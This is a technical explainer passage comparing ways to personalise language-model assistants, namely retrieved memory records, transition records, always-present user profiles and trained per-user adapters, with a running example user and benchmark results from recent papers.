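A life event is weaker evidence that someone's preferences have changed than a benchmark with one correct answer suggests. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events caused no such shift, so a system that rewrote Marta's preferences whenever her life changed would often be wrong. The nursery message gives the system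 a good reason to ask her about morning meetings before it replaces the record.

### Storing the change itself

The sentence that Li and colleagues added by hand is close to what *TRANSMEM* tries to generate and store automatically. When a message concerns a familiar topic but mentions new people, things or constraints, the system treats it as a possible sign of change. After several such messages have accumulated, a language model compares them with the stored facts and writes a transition record with five fields:

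```
( old preference, new preference, type of change, reason, valid from )
```

For Marta, these could be morning meetings, afternoon meetings, replacement, the nursery run and 3 March.

The search begins with facts similar to the request and follows links from them to transition records, so it can get from the outdated record about mornings to its replacement. To stay relevant to the request, the system compares each linked record e with a vector C, which starts as the embedding of the request. After accepting a record, it changes C to γC + (1 − γ)E(e), where E(e) is the record's embedding and γ sets how much of the previous C to keep. The search stops when no linked record is similar enough to C or when the similarity drops too sharply.

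*TRANSMEM* reports the highest overall accuracy on PersonaMem, a benchmark of questions about users whose preferences evolve. With histories of about 121,000 tokens, it scored 64.7% with Qwen3.5-27B and 48.0% with Qwen3-8B, while the best rival memory systems scored 61.6% and 46.3%. With shorter histories, it led by 4.8 points with Qwen3.5-27B and 3.8 points with Qwen3-8B. The links contributed to this lead. On the shorter histories, Qwen3-8B scored 56.8% when the search followed the links and 54.3% when ordinary similarity search retrieved the transition records.

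*TRANSMEM*'s advantage almost vanished on questions about a user's latest preference. On the long histories, it scored 56.8% with the smaller model, compared with 56.6% for ordinary retrieval. With the larger model, it scored 69.2%, while Zep scored 70.5%. *TRANSMEM*'s clearest gains were in applying preferences to new situations. The method also depends on a language model detecting that a preference has changed, and the failed notes in *HorizonBench* show how difficult that can be when nobody states the change.

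### Ranking records by their value as evidence

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, replace similarity with a different measure. They ask how much a past message c raises the probability of the correct answer a to a request q:

```
value(c) = log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)
```

This is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, a standard measure of the strength of evidence. If the nursery message raises the probability of proposing an afternoon from 0.2 to 0.6, its value is log 3, or about 1.1. An old message about meetings that leaves the probability at 0.2 has a value of zero, however similar it is to the request.

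The correct answer is available during training but not when Marta makes a new request, so the system first selects 10 or 20 messages by how much each raises the probability of the request itself. A Qwen3.5-9B model, fine-tuned on the values above, then decides whether to use memory and picks at most five messages. The fine-tuning also teaches it to answer questions from the selected messages.

The system averaged 84.9% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 65.6% for MemoryBank, the best rival memory system, and 64.1% with the full history. Most of this gain seems to come from the fine-tuning. When Qin and colleagues trained the same system on labels based on ordinary similarity, it still averaged 82.6%. Without fine-tuning, even selection by the true values, which requires knowing the correct answer, reached only 66.1%.

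On MemBench-High, whose questions require the system to infer preferences, training on labels from the new measure gave 77.3% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for labels based on similarity. On PersonaMem the two kinds of labels gave identical results, but that test had only 74 questions about three personas. The measure is a promising way to find indirect evidence, but its contribution is much smaller than the 19-point lead over MemoryBank.

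### Steering the search towards one user

VARS changes the ranking in another way, by adding a personal bonus to each record's score:

```
score(m) = reranker score(q, m) + z_u · v_m
```

Here v_m is a compressed embedding of the record, 256 numbers long, and z_u is a vector of the same length for the user. The user vector combines a long-term part, which persists between sessions, with a short-term part, which starts at zero in each session. The system updates both parts using the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" count as approval and move the vector towards the records just used, while words such as "redo" move it away. A correction factor reduces the update if the bad answer probably had a cause other than retrieval.

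The VARS experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and programming tasks. Sixty simulated users, each with many style preferences, went through 60 sessions. A session timed out if the task wasn't finished within ten turns.

| Method | Tasks completed | Sessions timed out | Words needed from the user, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Summaries of past sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
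| Ordinary retrieval | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

Ordinary retrieval caused far more timeouts than having no memory. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* attributes this to retrieval returning noisier sets of preferences as the memory grows, which leads the model to hedge or give unfocused answers. VARS avoided most of these timeouts. It completed more tasks than summaries did, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also had fewer timeouts and needed fewer user tokens, and these differences were significant, though only narrowly for timeouts.

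It is less clear how much the user vector contributes. VARS differs from ordinary retrieval only in the vector, which suggests that the vector has a large effect. But the long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033 after 60 sessions, and their similarity between users barely correlated overall with shared preferences (0.04). The vector also makes the memory harder to inspect. Marta could still read and edit every record, but she could not tell from the vector's 256 numbers why the system kept choosing one record over another.

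## Compressing a history into a user profile

A user profile needs no search because software puts the same short text into every prompt. Marta's wish for short answers reaches the model whether she asks about train times or tax law. But the system must choose in advance which parts of her history to include, and must reword them to fit.

### Writing the profile and keeping it current

In most designs, a language model reads the user's history and summarises it following a general instruction. For one of its training experiments, *MIRROR* (2026) instructs the model to report on the user's preferences in content, organisation, tone, terminology, sentence structure and level of detail. The model may not quote whole sentences from the history, and software then cuts the report to a fixed number of tokens.

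A user profile has to be rewritten when new evidence arrives. In OpenAI's code example *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a travel assistant collects short notes during a session, and GPT-5 mini merges them into the long-term notes afterwards. OpenAI calls this merging the most error-prone stage.

Small losses add up when each version of a profile is written from the previous one. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20. Rebuilding the profile from the original records avoids this but requires reading them all again. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents a training method intended to improve the updates. A model writes several summaries of the early part of a user's history, then updates one of them with later events. Training rewards summaries that help another model predict what the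 user chose next.

Preparing summaries in advance goes back at least to Richardson, Kar and colleagues' *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023). Their answering model, FlanT5-base, could read only 512 tokens, which on some tasks left room for about four items from a user's past. They had GPT-3.5 summarise the history beforehand, so the summary added almost no delay when a request arrived. In one task, the model had to pick which of two papers a researcher would cite. It was right 51.6% of the time with no user data, 70.9% with four of the researcher's past papers, and 73.8% with only the summary.

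The exception was headline writing, where FlanT5 imitated a journalist slightly better when given four past articles with their headlines than when given one article plus a summary. That seems plausible, since a writing style, unlike a list of research interests, doesn't fit into a sentence. Richardson and colleagues also wrote a separate summary instruction for every task, whereas a general assistant has to write one profile before it knows what the user will ask.

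### What a summary leaves out

Suppose that record 218 in Marta's memory is accurate and a model condenses it for her profile:

```
record 218:  afternoon meetings since 3 March, except with the Tokyo team
             source: Marta's message in session 41
profile:     prefers afternoon meetings
```

The exception is the most obvious loss. If Marta works in Berlin, then in June an assistant that follows the profile will propose 3 p.m. to colleagues for whom it is 10 p.m. Without the date, the system can't tell whether the line is newer than an old email asking for mornings, so the next rewrite may restore the outdated preference. Without the source, neither Marta nor the system can check whether she said this or a model guessed it. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists precise source tracking as an advantage of external records, and a profile usually loses it.

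The printed output of OpenAI's example shows similar losses. One merge shortened the note "User usually prefers aisle seats" to "Prefers aisle seats". The user had typed "Remember that I am vegetarian", which the assistant saved as "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)". The merge kept only the preference for vegetarian meals when travelling. The instructions probably contributed, because they call for one short sentence per note and include "Prefers aisle seats" as an example of good phrasing.

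### Training a profile for its effect on answers

An ordinary summariser is designed to describe the history well. Several newer methods instead train the summariser to produce whatever text most improves the later result. *RLPF* (2024), an early example, rewarded summaries from which another model could predict the user's next activity, and added a reward for suitable length.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, apply the idea to answers. Their training data contain, for each request x, an answer y⁺ that the user preferred and an answer y⁻ that the user rejected. A good summary z should make the first more probable and the second less probable:

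```
margin(z) = log [ P(y⁺ | x, z) / P(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ P(y⁻ | x, z) / P(y⁻ | x) ]
reward(z) = log σ( β · margin(z) )
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the line "wants short answers" doubles the probability of the answer Marta chose and halves the probability of the one she rejected, the margin is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. A line that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor has a margin of zero. The summariser writes eight candidates for each user, and training makes it more likely to write those with above-average rewards. A penalty keeps its wording close to that of the untrained model.

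The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, both to write the summaries and to answer. For each user, the model had four labelled pairs of answers as evidence, or eight for role-play. GPT-4o judged whether the personalised answer suited the user better than Llama's ordinary answer. The score is the percentage of times it did, so 50% means no improvement.

| What the answering model received | Tokens added (explanations) | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
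|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled pairs | 3,175 | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Summary by the untrained model | 536 | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Summary by the trained model | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |

Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained model to write short summaries, it used 79 tokens and scored 47.5% on explanations.

A summary can't contain more information about the user than the labelled pairs it came from, but it can work better because a small model uses the pairs badly. Chen and colleagues show that their training loss splits into two parts, the information a summary gives about the user's choice and the error the answering model makes in using it. The advantage of compression should therefore shrink as models improve, and there is some sign of this. Eight other models averaged 70.8% on explanations with the same summaries and 63.1%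 with the labelled pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 did better with the pairs (79.4% against 70.9%), and Claude 4 Sonnet did about equally well with either.

The explanations benchmark is also unusually easy to compress because its users differ in which of five educational levels they want. One learned summary described a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions". Fifty tokens are plenty for a preference like that, but would not be enough for Marta's. The method also assumes that preferences are stable.

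A more serious problem is that the reward does not measure accuracy. If describing Marta as an impatient executive produced the short answers she likes, training would favour that description even if it were false, and she would see it when she opened her profile. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that naive summaries made its search worse, and it adds a factuality score to the reward. However, the reward is zero whenever the summary leads to a wrong prediction, so accuracy counts only for summaries that are already useful. In a related LinkedIn project, *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 20 employees rated the accuracy of their own summaries at 4.05 out of 5 on average. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) summarises what students know. Its method can also reward a summary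 for reproducing past answers that the summariser did not see, which ties the summary more closely to the student's record.

### Profiles against full histories and retrieval

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary, untrained profile with the alternatives in a setting where similarity search has little to match. It uses 3,504 synthetic users, each with two to four conversations about work and hobbies that hint at the user's personality and occupation. In one task, the user describes a distressing event and the model has to choose among eight ways of coping, such as turning to friends or seeing the event differently. The correct choice depends on the user's personality. In the other task, the model judges whether the user's job matches the interests their hobbies suggest.

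A model wrote each profile without predefined categories. The table gives average accuracy for six open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-235B, on 128 test users.

| What the model received | Coping strategy | Job matches interests |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Passages from keyword search | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Passages from search by meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
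| Summarised profile | 24.2% | 62.2% |

The profile did best on both tasks among the methods that leave parameters unchanged, but only by small margins. Fine-tuning did far better than the profile on jobs and worse on coping. On jobs, the profile's advantage over the full history amounts to fewer than two of the 128 users per model, and three of the six models did better with the full history. On coping, the profile beat the full history with every model, but it was less than three points better than giving the model no information about the user.

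These scores measure agreement with a table that links personality traits to coping strategies. Jiang and colleagues based the table on average tendencies in psychological research. It assigns all 713 highly neurotic users either avoidance or the suppression of unwanted thoughts, though an anxious person might want neither. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links are weak starting assumptions for users who have given no better evidence, and that they "should not override direct user preferences or feedback".

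### Fields the user set and traits the system inferred

The warning matters because many profiles mix the two kinds of information. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a single profile that holds a user's name, age, preferences, interests and personality traits, all supplied by a model. In a profile like this, an entry such as "anxious" looks as certain as "prefers email".

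Suppose the system wrongly infers from a few hurried messages that Marta is anxious. If it stores the guess in one memory record, retrieval might select that record for 2% of her next 1,000 requests, or 20. If it stores the guess in her profile, all 1,000 prompts would include it. If the guess spoils one in ten of the answers to prompts that include it, it would spoil two answers when stored in the record and 100 when stored in the profile. These numbers are invented, and a retrieved record may well influence an answer more than a line in a profile does. But even if the guess were five times as likely to spoil an answer when retrieved from the record, storing it in the profile would still spoil ten times as many answers.

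A wrong trait is also harder to notice than a wrong record about meetings, which produces a wrong meeting time that Marta can correct. The trait may make hundreds of answers slightly too soothing, and she would have no reason to suspect a line in her profile. The next rewrite of the profile can make the error worse, because the model treats the old guess as an established fact and may interpret new messages based on it.

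A guess about a user's preference is therefore safer in a memory record than in the profile until the user confirms it. The instructions for OpenAI's travel assistant are stricter, allowing it to save only what the user has stated or clearly confirmed.

### Fixed fields or free notes

OpenAI's example combines fields and notes. The fields include seat preference, loyalty status and visas. Software can check that a field has a valid value and pass it to a booking tool without showing it to the model. Notes are for preferences with conditions, such as "For trips shorter than a week, user generally prefers not to check bags", which would need several fields and some logic to connect them. OpenAI recommends moving a preference from a note to a field when the user has confirmed it repeatedly, and keeping preferences that change or depend on context as notes, possibly with an expiry date.

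The published code also contains some traps:

- The preference for aisle seats is both a field and a note. The merging step updates only notes, so a traveller who switched permanently to window seats would still have "aisle" in the field, which OpenAI's recommended precedence trusts more than the note.
- Only the six most recent notes enter the prompt. An allergy that the user mentioned three years ago would be among the first to drop out, which is a good reason to make it a field.
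- The instructions tell the model to prefer the newer of two conflicting notes, but the software removes the dates before it shows the notes to the model.
- All the fields go into the prompt, including loyalty numbers and the passport's expiry date, although OpenAI advises developers to leave out anything that doesn't improve a decision.

### When the profile should only point to a record

A profile is the better store for a preference that applies to most requests, rarely changes and still makes sense in one line, such as Marta's wish for short answers. A profile can also help when a preference matters to requests that don't resemble it, as with the picnic and the hay fever, because the model receives the preference even when a search would miss it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for choosing an always-present profile for travel, though it offers no measurements.

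Meeting times are a poor fit, because the short version is wrong for the Tokyo team. The profile can contain a pointer instead:

```
answer length:  short (set by Marta)
meetings:       read record 218 before proposing a time
```

The pointer takes up about as much space as the faulty summary, and the date, exception and source stay in the record. If Marta changes her mind, the system has only one copy to correct. The model may still not follow the pointer, so it is safer for software to fetch record 218 whenever the assistant opens the calendar.

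Her allergy is harder to handle. Putting it in the profile would send health information to the model with every request, even a request to format a citation. A pointer limits that exposure, but the software then has to recognise every request that involves food, including ones that don't mention it, such as "Plan my sister's birthday."

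## Training a personal adapter

Marta's email style is hard to sum up in one line of a profile, but an adapter can learn it from her 600 past emails without a written description.

### From past emails to trained parameters

Training requires pairs, each with a request x and the answer y that the user would want. Marta's sent folder contains only the answers, so software has to supply the requests. For a reply, it can use the message she was answering. For other emails, a language model can write a one-line summary to serve as the request, such as "Tell the landlord that the heating has failed again." *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind from Reddit, with a summary of each post as the request and the post as the answer.

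Most methods train in two stages. Developers first train one shared LoRA on pairs from many other people and merge it into the base model, which teaches the model the task itself, for example that an email opens with a greeting. They then freeze the result, attach an empty adapter for Marta and train only that adapter on her pairs. Training adjusts the adapter Δ_u to reduce this loss:

```
loss(Δ_u) = − Σ_i Σ_t log P( y_i,t | x_i, y_i,1, …, y_i,t−1 ; θ + Δ_u )
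```

The sums run over her emails i and the tokens t in each. Suppose Marta always signs off with "Cheers". If the model assigns that word a probability of 5% after her last line, the word adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 60%, it adds only about 0.5. Every token has the same weight in the loss, so the adapter learns her greetings, punctuation and colleagues' names together.

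The size of the adapter follows from the shape of the matrices. Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Developers often adapt two matrices per layer, the query and value matrices, which belong to the part of the layer that relates tokens to one another. With rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns:

```
one matrix:         8 × 4,096 (A) + 4,096 × 8 (B)    =     65,536 parameters
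one user:           65,536 × 2 matrices × 32 layers  =  4,194,304 parameters
at 16 bits each:    4,194,304 × 2 bytes              ≈  8.4 MB
one million users:                                   ≈  8.4 TB
```

An 8.4 MB adapter is small compared with a full copy of the model, which takes about 14 GB. But adapters for a million users would take 8.4 TB, enough to make developers ask whether each user needs all 4.19 million numbers.

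### From four million personal numbers to eight

OPPU (One PEFT Per User) gives every user a private adapter. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA. In the comparison by Sui and colleagues, each OPPU adapter has the 4.19 million parameters calculated above. Users share only the base model and the task training, so each adapter needs its own training run.

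A second design replaces these runs with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for phones. The phone's own language model, with a small extra LoRA attached, reads examples of the user's writing and turns them into one vector. For each matrix A and B in the adapter, a small two-layer network then converts that vector into the matrix. Because these networks have a narrow middle layer, each matrix is roughly a mix of learned building blocks, in proportions that depend on the user's vector.

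To train the hypernetwork, Augenstein and colleagues split each training user's examples into two groups. The hypernetwork makes an adapter from the first group, and the loss measures how well the adapted model predicts the second. This training happens once, on servers, and afterwards a phone only has to run the networks forwards. Training an adapter on the phone would need far more memory than most phones can spare.

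On two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 1 2B, the generated adapters matched or beat individually trained ones in nearly every test. The tests used ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the words the user wrote. For product reviews and Reddit posts, more than three-quarters of users did better with a generated adapter than with a single shared adapter in almost all configurations. But the hypernetwork that generates the adapters can only recombine what it learned from other people, so Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly. They think only training on that person's own data would help much.

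A generated adapter can also be less personal than it looks. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generated Qwen2.5-7B adapters for different users and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction. Adapters from P2P, an earlier hypernetwork that works from a written profile of the user, had a similarity of 0.998. Those from WASP, which reads the user's raw interactions, had a similarity of 0.572. Anyone who uses a hypernetwork should therefore test it with another user's history. If the answers are just as good, the adapter is mostly improving performance on the task for everyone.

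*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its system, TAP-PER, places a few vectors in front of the request. The model processes them like words, although they correspond to no text. One part of the prefix, P_u, is specific to the user and stays the same for every request. P_u has 130 times fewer parameters than an OPPU adapter, or about 32,000 if the adapter has 4.19 million.

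TAP-PER computes the other part, P_q, afresh for each request. A small network gives every record j in the user's history a relevance score s_j, and the system lowers the score of older records:

```
adjusted score  =  s_j − λ_t · log(1 + age of the record) − λ_o · log(1 + number of places back)
P_q             =  projection of the weighted average of all the records' vectors
prefix          =  P_u + P_q
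```

Training sets λ_t and λ_o, so the system learns how quickly old evidence should lose influence. A LoRA that all users share helps the model respond to the prefix. TAP-PER also needs a vector for every past record, which reduces the storage it saves per user. If the system kept all the vectors for 600 emails, they would take about 4.9 MB at 16 bits, more than half the size of a private adapter.

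LINEUP, the system that Sui and colleagues propose, goes furthest. It has a shared bank of 32 small adapters of rank 4, which Sui and colleagues call factors, and it uses them as follows:

1. Software averages the user's history into a vector of 256 numbers. From this vector, the system scores all 32 factors and keeps the best 4 or 16 as candidates.
2. The current request adjusts the scores. The system blends four of the candidates, weighted by their scores, into one adapter for that request.
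3. Eight numbers c_u, which belong to the user, correct the model's intermediate values h: the model uses h + V·c_u, where the matrix V is the same for everyone.

For a new user, the system trains only the eight numbers. It makes a first guess at them from the user's history, then improves that guess in ten training steps.

| Design | What the user's own state contains | For one million users | What it also needs from the history for each request |
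|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 4.19 million parameters | 8.4 TB | Nothing |
| WASP | An adapter and a summary state, 8.7 MB together | 8.7 TB | Nothing |
| TAP-PER | About 32,000 numbers | About 64 GB | A vector for every record |
| LINEUP | 8 numbers | 16 MB, plus 151 MB that all users share | 256 numbers that summarise it |

With few users, the shared bank isn't worth its size. LINEUP takes less space than OPPU from 17 users upwards.

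### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues designed LINEUP after examining adapters that OPPU had trained separately for each user. An adapter changes a weight matrix by D = BA. They took the changes for one group of users and found the 32 output directions in which those changes were largest. They then measured how much of the "energy" of other users' changes, meaning the sum of the squared entries of D, lay in these directions:

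```
share captured = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²
```

Q is the matrix whose columns are the 32 directions. Since the output has 4,096 dimensions, 32 random directions should capture 32/4,096, or 0.78%.

Adapters could overlap simply because they all learned the same task. To check this, Sui and colleagues pooled the training examples, randomly assigned them to invented users and trained an adapter for each user.

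| Task | Directions from other real users | Directions from invented users | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging movies | 54.1% | 37.7% | 0.78% |
| Categorising news | 62.1% | 41.1% | 0.78% |
| Writing titles for papers | 67.9% | 53.6% | 0.78% |
| Rewording tweets | 62.0% | 46.2% | 0.78% |

The overlap is much larger than for random directions, but invented users, made by grouping examples at random, are the better comparison. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the overlap appears with these invented users too, so most of it comes from the task and the training rather than from tastes that people share. Grouping the examples by real person adds 14 to 21 percentage points.

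The result also doesn't mean that eight numbers per user are enough, because two users can share an output direction and still differ in what triggers it. If a developer fixed the 32 directions, B would shrink from 4,096 × 8 numbers to 32 × 8, but A would stay the same size, so the file would only halve.

A separate analysis by Sui and colleagues gives further reason to doubt private adapters. They calculated how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help each request. The benefits were more similar between two requests from the same user than between requests from different users (rank correlations of 0.145 against 0.008 for movies, and 0.400 against 0.059 for news). Yet 82.7% of the variation for movies, and 61.3% for news, was between requests from the same user. The best adjustment depended more on the request than on the user, but a private adapter makes the same adjustment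 for every request.

LINEUP did better than OPPU on all six tasks they took from LaMP, a standard personalisation benchmark. Both used Llama-2-7B.

| Task (measure) | Task training only | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging movies (accuracy) | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Categorising news (accuracy) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error in stars, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
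| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Writing titles for papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Rewording tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

Some of these margins are small. PerFit, which stores 0.79 million numbers per user, reached 81.8% on news, and LINEUP's result varied by about half a point between training runs. The tests for ratings, titles and tweets have only about 110 questions each.

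LINEUP's eight personal numbers contribute little to its accuracy. On movies, LINEUP scores 17.5 points higher than task training alone. Blending shared factors accounts for 16.4 of those points, correcting the model with the first guess at the eight numbers adds 0.5, and training those numbers adds 0.6. When Sui and colleagues replaced the candidates chosen from the user's history with random ones, accuracy fell to 49.7%, barely above task training alone. LINEUP's gain therefore comes mainly from software that uses the user's history to choose among shared parts, and almost none of it comes from parameters trained for that user.

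The user's own parameters mattered more in TAP-PER, which was tested on the same movie task with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. It raised accuracy from 59.5% to 75.1%, and removing the trained user prefix cut that to 65.7%, so the prefix accounted for 9.4 of the 15.6 points gained. The difference may come from the designs, since LINEUP's shared bank leaves less for the personal part to do. Both results suggest that these tasks need fewer than 4.19 million private parameters. They don't establish that eight parameters would be enough for Marta's emails, although LINEUP also beat OPPU at writing abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts.

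### Updating an adapter when preferences change

An adapter trained in January reflects Marta's preferences as they were in January. Retraining it on all her emails after each new batch takes a lot of compute and gives the old emails as much weight as the new ones. Training only on the new batch risks overwriting preferences that still hold. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and Xie and colleagues propose different rules for deciding when new evidence justifies an update.

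SPRInG scores each new interaction by how badly the current adapter predicts it:

```
score = − log( p_adapter / p_base ) + α · log p_base
```

Here p_adapter and p_base are the probabilities that the model gives to the user's text with and without the adapter, and the logarithms are averages per token. The first term is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the unadapted model does, which suggests that the user has changed. The second term penalises text that the base model finds very improbable, because such text may be garbled. With invented numbers and α = 0.2:

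| New email | log p_base | log p_adapter | First term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Marta's new, more formal style | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| In her old style | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Garbled by a faulty export | −6.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The garbled email would rank first without the second term. SPRInG then trains the existing adapter only on the highest-scoring share of the batch. After the update, it rescores these interactions and those it kept earlier. If the adapter still predicts an interaction badly, SPRInG stores it in a small external memory. When a request resembles a stored interaction, the system computes the next token's probabilities with and without the stored text in the prompt and averages the two.

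Kim and Kim tested this on 200 people's abstracts and product reviews, divided into five successive periods. Training on the selected interactions gave results 8.0% better than training on all of them. Adding the external memory improved results by up to 23.2% over the adapter alone, so the adapter evidently missed a good deal. A weakness of SPRInG is that it always selects the top share of each batch, so it trains on something even if the user hasn't changed.

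WASP can decide not to update at all. For each new chunk of interactions, it calculates a surprise value u_t, which is positive if the current adapter predicts the user's text worse than the base model does. It then keeps a running total:

```
S_t = max( 0, S_t−1 + u_t )        update when S_t ≥ h, then set S to 0
```

Suppose h is 0.25, the value that Xie and colleagues use, and Marta's emails become more formal in the second of five weeks. The surprise values are again invented:

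| Week | Surprise u_t | Running total S_t | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.17 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | Update with all five weeks |

One odd week doesn't trigger an update, but several slightly odd weeks do. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of predictable emails doesn't delay the response to a later change. If the total could go negative, it would have been −0.30 after week 1 and still −0.02 in week 5.

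WASP needs no training to update a user's adapter. It carries a fixed-size summary of the user from one update to the next, combines it with the new interactions and generates a new adapter. With a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining an OPPU adapter takes over 100 times as much computation as a WASP update.

Xie and colleagues tested whether WASP can tell a changed preference from one the user hasn't mentioned lately. Synthetic users first rated films in four genres. A second set of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and left out the rest. The table shows how often the model then correctly predicted the user's opinion of a new film.

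| Method | Preference confirmed | Preference reversed | Preference not mentioned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| WASP without the update | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP with the update | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

OPPU's 51.4% on reversed preferences is close to chance, as one would expect after training on two old ratings and two new ones that contradict them, with nothing to indicate that the new ones count for more. WASP's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about real users, because it had trained on 96,000 artificial histories built in the same way. On real product reviews, continual updates raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.329 to 0.336. The threshold mattered even less. Averaged over reviews and abstracts, h = 0.25 gave 0.371 and h = 1 gave 0.369, so a developer could probably update less often with almost no loss.

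### Too few examples

A private adapter has millions of parameters, and a new user provides little data for setting them. Sui and colleagues limited how many past articles each method could use when categorising news for a user. Task training alone scored 78.3%.

| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | Full history (220 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerFit | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
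| OPPU | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| LINEUP | 80.6% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 82.2% |

OPPU did not improve measurably as the number of records rose from 1 to 32. PerFit did worse than no personalisation until it had far more than 32 records, presumably because it overfitted to the few it had. A developer who gives every new user an adapter after a week may make their answers worse. Marta's 600 emails are a better basis, but only if they cover the kinds of email she will ask for. If 580 of them are short replies to colleagues, only 20 are left to cover every other kind.

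### Forgetting

Systems that repeatedly update one state can lose old evidence even when it is still true. *DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on this loss. Suppose two histories differ only in one early segment, and each later update shrinks the resulting difference in the state to at most a fraction κ of its previous size. After n of these updates, at most κⁿ of the difference remains, which is about 12% when κ = 0.9 and n = 20.

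To fix this, they combine two summaries of the history before generating the adapter. One is a weighted average of all segments, so early evidence doesn't have to pass through later updates. But an average is the same in any order, so it can't show whether a user moved from mornings to afternoons or the other way. The other summary therefore processes the segments in sequence and records where each differs from a prediction based on the earlier ones. With Qwen3-4B, the combination scored 54.2% on the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark, compared with 48.1% for the average alone and 49.8% for the sequential summary alone.

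### Training on conversations and using the result for tasks

LaMP makes adapters look easier to train than they are, because its user histories consist of examples of the task being tested. In its film-tagging task, the history is a set of films with the user's tags, and the test is to tag a new film, whereas an assistant's history is mostly conversation. An adapter trained to predict the messages in a chat about the user's hay fever learns to continue such chats, but it isn't trained to avoid suggesting a meadow when the user later wants a picnic.

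Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this gap. They gave users' conversation histories directly to Doc-to-LoRA, an existing network that converts text into adapters. The resulting adapters scored 24.9% on PersonaMem-v2 and 30.1% on PrefEval, another benchmark of how well models follow users' preferences. The same Qwen3-4B model with no information about the user scored 28.5% and 37.7%, so converting a history into parameters can be worse than ignoring it. When they kept the converter frozen but used correct answers to later questions to train the steps that combine its outputs, the scores rose to 54.2% and 86.8%. The direct version may have failed partly because it couldn't integrate several conversations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

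This is a reason to train Marta's adapter on pairs that resemble her future requests, such as a summary and the email she wrote. Her chats with the assistant are a poor substitute because the assistant wrote half the text.

### One file with many preferences

Suppose Marta decides to stop signing off with "Cheers". The adapter stores the sign-off in the same parameters as her tone, punctuation and everything else it learned from the 600 emails, so nobody can edit it separately, as they could with a memory record. The developer can correct the emails and retrain, or add an instruction to the prompt. Deleting the adapter would also delete the style she wants to keep.

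The file may also contain details nobody meant to store. If ten of the emails mention a colleague's operation or Marta's own blood tests, training raises the probability of those words along with the rest. Her ban on storing health details then depends on a filter that removes such passages before training, because she can't check the adapter afterwards. LINEUP's eight numbers could hold far less of this, though they are no easier to read. The history LINEUP relies on still contains the original text.

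### Serving many adapters

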